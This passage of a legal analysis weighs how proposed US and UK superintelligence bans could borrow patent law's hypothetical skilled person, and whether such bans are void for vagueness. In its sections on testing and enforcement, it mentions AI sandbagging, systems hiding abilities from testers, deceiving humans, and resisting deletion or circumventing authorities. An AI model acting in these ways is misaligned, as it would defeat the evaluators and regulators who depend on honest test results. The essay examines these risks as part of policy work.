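In the third result, Alpöge used an internal AI model to generate an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof exists only in Lean, a program that checks proofs. A comparator limited to public tools could not use that model. If the law instead allowed the comparator any tool that at least one person had used, one person's access would raise the comparator for everyone, and the ban would not cover the model because its own user could match it with its help.

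It is also debatable whether the proof demonstrates a human's ability or a system's. Tao describes Alpöge as its human author, but also says that the proof's strategy still has to be extracted from it. A regulator could adapt the US patent office's test for inventors who use AI, and count a result as human performance only if a person had a definite idea of the solution, not just a general goal.

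### One field against many

Patent law usually begins with one invention and one problem, and it can extend the field when the problem requires it. In *Innovention Toys*, the articles about the electronic game counted as prior art for a physical one because the problem was designing an entertaining strategy game, and the elements of a game are the same in plastic or software.

A superintelligence threshold has no single problem to start from. The skilled person can be a team, but tribunals want a reason for each member. Ni describes a 2025 case about a medical treatment in which the patent office's appeal board refused to require degrees in both engineering and medicine, because the party proposing the requirement had offered no explanation or evidence. By that standard, a panel of every kind of specialist would be a poor comparator, since surgeons, translators, tax lawyers and chemists don't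 work together on a common problem. A separate comparison in each field, with people who do that work, fits patent practice better.

Patent law has no method for combining results across fields. Suppose a system beats the specialists by 5 points in each of eight fields and loses by 30 points in each of two others. It exceeds them in most fields but trails them by 2 points on average. A patent tribunal never needs to combine scores like these, so a legislature would have to say whether to count the fields won or average the scores, and whether some fields matter more than others.

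### Testing an ability that can change

A patent's claims define the invention in writing, but no written definition exists for a system's general ability. Testers have to infer that ability from a sample of tasks, and a better prompt or additional software may reveal more of it. OpenAI therefore treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The system may also distort the result through what OpenAI's 2025 framework calls "sandbagging", responding to tests in a way that differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. One response the company proposes is to use a conservative upper estimate of the model's real ability.

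Patent law has no remedy for sandbagging, and its nearest device is the written claim. A regulator could similarly require a developer to state the limits of its system's abilities, and treat a system that exceeded those limits as a new one that needed a new assessment. Testers would then have definite limits to check, but they still would not know whether they had tested thoroughly enough.

Patent law is more useful for the part of Sanders and Casar's definition that covers a system someone "can easily" modify to match or exceed humans. Whether a modification is easy depends on who would make it, so a tribunal could adapt the skilled person standard and ask whether an ordinary AI engineer, using the field's routine methods, would have had a reasonable expectation of success. As in *Kubin*, the gene cloning case, nobody would need to have carried out the work.

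The definition would then contain two humans, an engineer and a comparator. A more capable engineer could easily turn more systems into superintelligence, which would widen the ban, while a more capable comparator would narrow it. Better AI tools would probably improve both. Because it is hard to predict which effect would be larger, a legislature that let both standards follow technology would not know whether its ban was widening or narrowing.

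### Deciding before training

A patent tribunal judges an invention that already exists, but a ban on developing superintelligence requires at least some decisions before anyone has trained the system, when there are no test results to judge.

Patent law's test of a reasonable expectation of success can also be adapted, because it concerns what people could have predicted before they did the work. An agency could ask whether an ordinary AI engineer who knew the planned computing power, data and training method would expect the system to cross the threshold. The test would work for predictable improvements but miss surprises, which matter more under a ban than in patent law. Ni lists unexpected results among the secondary considerations that can support a patent, whereas an unexpectedly capable system is one that the agency enforcing a ban has failed to stop.

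Patent law's secondary considerations have plausible counterparts for systems that already exist. A system might solve problems that capable experts with good tools had failed to solve for years (failure of others), or employers might replace expert teams with it (commercial success). Such evidence would reduce the need to imagine a human or choose test tasks, but it has familiar weaknesses. Employers may prefer a system only because it is cheap, and solving one famous problem is weak evidence of performance across many fields.

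Near-simultaneous discovery can instead suggest that a solution was within ordinary reach. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced a Navier-Stokes singularity in September 2026, 12 hours after Buckmaster announced his work with Alpöge. By analogy, the timing suggests that mathematicians using AI were not far behind OpenAI's system. But the two announcements covered different results, and the parties disagree about whether OpenAI's effort was independent.

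All this evidence comes too late for a decision about training. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives an early and a late sign for its most serious category of AI self-improvement. The early sign is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The late sign is that the company sustains, for several months, a pace of one full model generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Either sign would require the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Commercial success and the failure of others resemble the late sign. An agency would have to test systems repeatedly during training to find an early one, and patent law has no procedure for examining an unfinished invention at intervals.

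Hindsight would again be a problem if a court reviewed the agency's decision after an accident. Judges who knew what the system had done would tend to think any competent engineer should have expected it. A rule modeled on patent law's filing-date rule would limit the evidence to what people knew when training began, but this would help only a little.

### Which mistakes can be undone?

When the Federal Circuit found the error in *Innovention Toys*, it set aside both the finding that the game was not obvious and the permanent injunction against MGA. MGA had presumably lost some sales because of the mistake, but the trial judge could reconsider the question. Patent law can tolerate a good deal of indeterminacy because most of its errors can be corrected in this way.

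Wrongly prohibiting an AI system is also a fairly correctable error, because the agency can permit the system later, although people may meanwhile go without medicines or other benefits it would have produced. Wrongly permitting one may not be correctable at all. Sanders and Casar would have the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that officials can find every copy and that the system cannot stop them from deleting it.

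Patent law handles uncertain cases through presumptions and burdens of proof. Copying its presumption that a granted patent is valid into superintelligence law would be a mistake. If an agency's approval of an AI system carried the same presumption, anyone who later found signs of danger would need clear and convincing evidence to make the agency withdraw it.

The device is more useful in reverse. Let *p* be the probability that a system is over the threshold, *C* the cost of wrongly permitting it and *D* the cost of wrongly prohibiting it. Prohibition has the lower expected cost when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when

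*p* > *D* / (*C* + *D*).

If wrongly permitting a system is as harmful as wrongly prohibiting one, the agency should prohibit systems that are more likely than not to be over the threshold. If wrongly permitting a system is 99 times as harmful, the agency should prohibit any system with more than a 1% chance of being over. The formula is only as reliable as the estimates of harm, and someone who considered *C* practically infinite would have to prohibit even spell checkers, since their chance of being over isn't exactly zero. An agency would therefore need some minimum of evidence before applying the presumption.

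OpenAI already follows a rule of this kind in some cases. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That burden of proof is more appropriate for an agency deciding whether to permit training than for a court deciding whether to send someone to prison.

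## Could so open a standard support a criminal ban?

A company that misjudges what the skilled person would have found obvious may lose a patent or have to pay damages, but nobody goes to prison, and patent infringement is not a crime in the United States. A developer who misjudged a superintelligence threshold could go to prison under proposed laws. Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In the United Kingdom, the campaign group ControlAI has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that would allow sentences of up to life in prison and company fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

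### When is a criminal law too vague?

American courts will not enforce a criminal law that is too vague, because the Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process. A law is too vague if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people wandering the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification. The law left each officer to decide whether a person's identification was good enough, and police had stopped Edward Lawson about 15 times in under two years.

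A law can be hard to apply without being vague. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact makes someone guilty, not when that fact is hard to prove. If a system hides some of its abilities during testing, prosecutors may struggle to prove that it outperforms humans, but that difficulty does not make the law vague. But if the law does not settle whether the human comparator is one person or a panel of specialists, then even with perfect tests, a jury cannot know whether a system that does ordinary professional work in surgery, translation, tax law and chemistry is illegal.

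### The "ordinary case" in *Johnson*

The closest precedent for an imaginary comparator in criminal law is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing firearms as a convicted felon, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. A federal law raised this to between 15 years and life for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses. It listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent, then added any felony that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury to someone. Prosecutors argued that the added words covered Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun.

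Under the court's precedents, judges had to ignore how Johnson had actually behaved with the shotgun and estimate how dangerous an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime was. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, repeated an appeal judge's question about whether to find the ordinary case by statistics, a survey, expert evidence, Google or gut instinct. In an ordinary case of witness tampering, the offender might offer a bribe or threaten violence, and a judge's choice between them would largely decide the result. The judge then had to decide how much risk was "serious", with only the four listed crimes as a guide, and it was unclear how dangerous those were. The court held that the two uncertainties together made the clause void. It had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases since 2007, and Scalia called this "a failed enterprise".

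A judge applying a ban on systems that exceed "human cognitive performance" would have to imagine the human, then decide by how much and in how many fields the system must outperform that human. Mandel blames a similar pair of uncertainties in patent law, an unclear skilled person and an unstated minimum advance, for inconsistent decisions on obviousness.

The resemblance is incomplete, because a superintelligence case would normally involve a real system with real test scores. The majority in *Johnson* did not doubt that a legislature may apply a loose standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, but it objected to applying one to something a judge had imagined. A ban on existing systems falls somewhere between the two, since only the human is imaginary. The case is much closer to *Johnson* when prosecutors rely on the part of Sanders and Casar's definition that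 covers systems someone could easily modify, because the machine is then imaginary too.

Real people can also take tests, which makes the human comparator easier to study than an ordinary crime. The Supreme Court did use statistics under the old clause. In 2009 it cited a report on 160 cases in which people had failed to report to prison or to return to custody after a temporary release. None had involved violence. But few other crimes had such useful figures. For a superintelligence ban, a regulator could produce the figures itself if the legislature had specified whom to test and which tools they could use. Otherwise, prosecutors and defendants would each test people whose results were likely to help their case.

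Under *Johnson*, a criminal ban could be void for vagueness even if some systems would be superintelligent by every measure. Scalia cited a 1921 decision that voided a law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely have broken it. However, the court has also held that defendants whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague for others. The two rules are hard to reconcile. The developer of an overwhelmingly capable system would rely on the first, and the prosecutor on the second.

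A court that found the ban too vague could read it narrowly instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks, which the law had always clearly covered. A court could similarly allow convictions only when a system outperforms every plausible human comparator, including the best experts with good tools. The ban would survive, but it would cover far fewer systems than its sponsors probably intend.

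### Matters of degree

The main precedent in the government's favor is *Nash v. United States* (1913). Prosecutors had charged officers of a turpentine and rosin company with conspiring to restrain trade. In 1911, the Supreme Court had interpreted the antitrust law to forbid only *undue* restraints. The officers objected that an honest businessman could now go to prison because a jury less competent than he was disagreed with him about which restraints were undue. Justice Holmes replied that the law is full of cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. Whether a killing is murder or manslaughter may depend on how dangerous the act was, and in 1913 a defendant who estimated the danger wrongly could be executed. The Court reversed the convictions because of faulty jury instructions but upheld the law.

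Holmes limited this argument a year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky*. Kentucky punished companies that combined to sell goods above their "real value", which its courts defined as the price under fair competition and normal market conditions. Because the combination already existed, a manufacturer could not observe that price and had to guess what buyers would have paid under those conditions. Holmes struck the law down and explained that *Nash* had dealt with "the actual, not with an imaginary condition other than the facts". Traders under the antitrust law also had many civil precedents and familiar business practice to guide them.

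The choice of human comparator therefore affects which of the two cases a ban would resemble. If the comparator is the measured score of 50 named chemists, a developer has to estimate a matter of degree about real facts, as in *Nash*. If it is what chemists in 2040 would have achieved with only the tools of 2021, the developer faces a problem more like the Kentucky manufacturer's, unless someone recorded chemists' scores in 2021. Superintelligence law would also start with no civil precedents. Courts could borrow some vocabulary from obviousness decisions, but a developer could not use those decisions to determine whether a particular model was legal.

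### Does intent cure vagueness?

Requiring proof of intent or knowledge can make an uncertain law fairer. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that exposed doctors to criminal penalties for misjudging, even in good faith, whether a fetus was viable. The justices noted that experts would often disagree about viability. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), by contrast, the court upheld a ban on drugs "substantially similar" to controlled ones. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant either knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it so, and this requirement eased any concern about vagueness.

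A similar rule would protect an AI company whose model turned out far more capable than anyone expected. It would do less for a company that knew its model's scores exactly but had to guess which humans the court would compare them with, because the company can't know whether its model exceeds the human standard until the law has defined that standard.

According to the sponsors' summary, the American bill penalizes anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. Attempted crimes normally require intent, but the summary does not specify what a developer must intend. A developer who trains a model believing it will fall short of human performance intends to build the system but not to break the law.

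Fair notice is also a problem for systems already on the market. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection seems strongest against the bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described the bill as banning systems that display these characteristics, but Stan reports that the official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. A company would need to know whether a characteristic is banned or only a warning sign, since chatbots can already deceive people. "Uplift" also requires a human comparator again, because it means how much better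 a person does with the system than without it.

### Clear enough for a skilled reader

Patent law has its own rule against vagueness, which applies to the claims that define an invention. *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014) concerned a heart-rate monitor for exercise machines. Biosig's patent required two electrodes for each hand, mounted in "spaced relationship", but did not specify the distance between them. The Federal Circuit had been accepting any claim that was not "insolubly ambiguous". The Supreme Court found this too lenient and required claims to inform skilled readers of an invention's scope with "reasonable certainty". It accepted that some uncertainty must remain, because language is imperfect and inventors need an incentive.

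The Federal Circuit reconsidered the patent in 2015 and upheld it again. Skilled readers could work out that both electrodes had to fit under one hand without being so close together that they acted as a single electrode. The spacing was meant to cancel out electrical signals from the user's muscles, and an engineer could test whether a particular distance did so.

A phrase without a number can therefore be reasonably clear if its purpose and test are known. "Significantly outperform" has no agreed test yet, and its purpose is open to argument. If a statute defined the margin as one large enough to prevent qualified people from supervising the system, evaluators would at least know what to investigate.

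Criminal laws must normally give ordinary people notice of what they prohibit, but the Supreme Court said in *Connally v. General Construction* (1926) that a law may use technical terms if the people it covers know them well enough to apply them correctly. AI developers could therefore hardly object to a precise technical test because laypeople would not understand it. But the jurors deciding whether to convict would usually have no technical training. The stakes also differ, since a patent owner who loses under *Nautilus* loses only the claim, while a convicted developer could go to prison. The need to encourage invention justifies leaving some uncertainty in patents, but it does not justify the same uncertainty in a criminal ban.

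### The British alternative

The UK bill largely avoids this difficulty because its definition doesn't use humans as a standard of performance. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping to write it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported its publication on September 7, 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists a motion on artificial superintelligence for the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP propose a bill in a short speech. The MP was Alex Sobel, of the governing Labour Party.

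Under section 3 of the draft, an AI system is superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to the country's security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the same definition from the bill as introduced, with "capability" in place of "capabilities". The firm also describes criminal offenses, controls on precursors and a duty to seek an international agreement, all of which are in the draft. It does not discuss sections 8 and 13, so the bill Sobel introduced could differ from the draft in those sections.

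The government declined to support the bill, and such bills rarely become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The government had earlier told the House of Lords that its AI Security Institute would help to identify pathways toward "any kind of superintelligence" and that the institute's findings would inform existing regulators (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*).

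Sobel had already tried a definition without a human comparator. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The later definition drops autonomy and international stability. A system that let criminals disable the police might therefore count as superintelligent even if they had to direct it at every step. Few people would call such a system superintelligent, though it would be dangerous.

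The definition has a clearer purpose than "exceeds human cognitive performance", and officials could test parts of it by letting a system attack a copy of a police network. It still depends indirectly on human ability, because a system is easier to stop if the police are better. If they acquire better defenses, including AI ones, a system that was illegal in 2027 might be legal in 2030. The result also depends on whether testers assume the system is confined to a laboratory or connected to the internet.

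British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament for vagueness, but they apply the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires that people be able to foresee what is criminal, if necessary with a lawyer's help. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a supermarket manager's conviction under a loose definition of medicines, because people in business can be expected to take special care in assessing legal risks. The court would probably be no more lenient with an AI company.

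### An expert and a reasonable person

The draft again uses hypothetical people in the parts that apply before anyone has built a superintelligence. Section 7 makes it an offense to develop one intentionally or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. It also covers work that facilitates development, including work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a "precursor skill". The four precursor skills are attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technologies such as weapons.

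Under section 13, an improvement is "material" if a hypothetical person with relevant expertise in evaluating AI would, on the evidence reasonably available at the time, consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. Ministers may set thresholds and test methods, but meeting or missing a threshold is only evidence of whether an improvement is material. Suppose a new model completes 48% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 40%. One expert may call this meaningful because the model can now carry out an entire attack, while another may think the score rose only because the model saw similar tasks during training.

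The definition of the expert applies only "for the purposes of this section", meaning section 13, where the penalty is a fine. Section 7, which carries the possible life sentence, uses the phrase "material improvement" without defining it. A court would probably use the expert from section 13 to interpret the phrase, but a defendant could argue that it should not. The draft has other drafting problems. For example, its section on fines refers to an offense under section 13(7), but the offense is in section 13(9).

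Section 8 adds a reasonable-person test for recklessness. Defendants are reckless if they ignored a substantial risk, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with "the same knowledge, expertise, and resources" would not have. The reasonable person's ability therefore depends on the defendant, whereas the ability of patent law's skilled person depends on the field, however gifted the inventor is. As a result, a leading laboratory must meet a higher standard than a student. A company might try to lower its standard by learning less about its own models, although failing to consider the risk can itself be reckless.

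The draft then presumes a substantial risk whenever the defendant's work materially improved a precursor skill. Any model much better at hacking than its predecessor would trigger the presumption, even if it was nowhere near able to defeat the army. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped. An individual could escape conviction by showing that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

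### Comparator or evaluator?

The expert in section 13 has a different job from the human in the American definition. A human comparator sets the level of performance, so a tribunal has to determine how well that person would do. An evaluator judges evidence, so a tribunal has to determine what that person would conclude from a system's test results. (The reasonable person in section 8 is a comparator of another kind, since the court compares their caution with the defendant's.)

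In patent law's obviousness test, the skilled person is a comparator whose ordinary work sets the level an inventor must exceed. Under *Nautilus*, the skilled person is closer to an evaluator, who reads a claim and decides what it covers.

The patent record supports using a hypothetical person as an evaluator somewhat better than as a comparator. A real expert can do an evaluator's job in front of the tribunal by reading the test report, giving an opinion and answering questions. In an obviousness case, an expert has to say what someone less able, who did not know the answer, would have thought of years ago. The evidence in *Nautilus* was also easier to check, because an engineer could try different spacings and measure the signals. The claim that the record favors the evaluator is an inference from how the two tasks differ, since none of the studies of patent decisions described so far compares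 how consistently courts perform them.

Using an evaluator does not supply a missing threshold, because two good evaluators can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether an increase is "meaningful". Mandel found that technical training did not make people better at judging obviousness, which is a reason not to expect too much from experts. Hindsight could also affect them, although the draft limits them to evidence available at the time.

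A ban could also combine the two roles by letting experts evaluate whether a system outperforms a group of real people whose scores are already on record, so neither the experts nor the comparator would have to be imaginary.

### How could an agency narrow the standard?

American drug law shows how an agency can turn a loose standard into a criminal rule that people can look up. Congress let the Attorney General temporarily ban a drug to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The government publishes the name of each drug it bans, so a dealer does not have to decide what counts as an imminent hazard. For superintelligence, an agency could publish the test method, the people who provided the human scores, their tools, the date and the required margin. Congress would need to give it that power explicitly, because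 courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024.

Published tests give good notice but are easy to evade. When the government listed particular drugs, chemists altered the molecules slightly, and Congress responded with the ban on "substantially similar" drugs that the court considered in *McFadden*. AI developers could likewise train a model to score just under the line while improving at everything the agency did not test. Keeping the tests secret would prevent this, but honest companies would then be unable to check their own models. The UK draft leans toward secrecy, since inspectors could forbid a developer from observing an evaluation or keeping its detailed results. An agency could compromise by publishing its method and sample questions but withholding the questions used in the real test.

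The agency would also have to decide how much legal weight a score carries. If it treats every system that scores below the threshold as legal, developers get certainty, but the public bears the risk that the test missed something. If a score is only evidence, as under the UK draft, the agency can still act against a system that passed, but developers can't be sure that a system that passes is legal.

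Presumptions can help an agency decide uncertain cases, but criminal courts can make only limited use of them. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury to presume the intent that prosecutors must prove. An American version of the UK draft's presumption of substantial risk would probably fail for the same reason if it bound the jury. An agency could still refuse permission for a system that had only a small chance of being over the threshold. But a court trying the developer for a crime would have to decide the question afresh and require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it could acquit the developer even if the agency had been right to stop the system.

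Advance rulings would let a company ask whether a planned system is legal before building it. Sanders and Casar's bill contains part of such a procedure, because companies would have to submit plans before development. If the agency said yes, the company could rely on that answer, since under *Raley v. Ohio* (1959) a state may not convict people for doing what its officials told them was allowed. But a mistaken ruling would also protect the developer until the agency withdrew it. Each ruling would cover only the system described in the plan, and training can produce abilities that nobody predicted. Other companies would learn from the rulings only if the agency published them, which could reveal trade secrets or dangerous methods.

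The UK draft contains a simpler power that would reduce the problem of notice even further. Ministers could order a particular company to stop a specified activity. They could do this even if the company had broken no rule, for example when one of its models was approaching a dangerous level of a precursor skill. Disobeying the order would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Ministers would have to apply an open standard when deciding whether to issue the order, but the company could learn what was forbidden by reading it. But ministers could stop only the projects they knew about, and a secret project may be the most dangerous.

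Sanders and Casar's bill could deal with secret projects by reserving long prison sentences for people who knowingly train advanced AI without a charter. According to Stan, the bill defines advanced AI by the amount of computation used in training, and any company that builds or sells it would eventually need a charter from the new department. A jury would then need to examine computing records and the defendant's knowledge, while the department would compare the system with humans when deciding whether to approve it. However, the department would have power over many systems that are nowhere near superintelligence, and the criminal ban would not cover a superintelligence trained with less computation than the bill's threshold.
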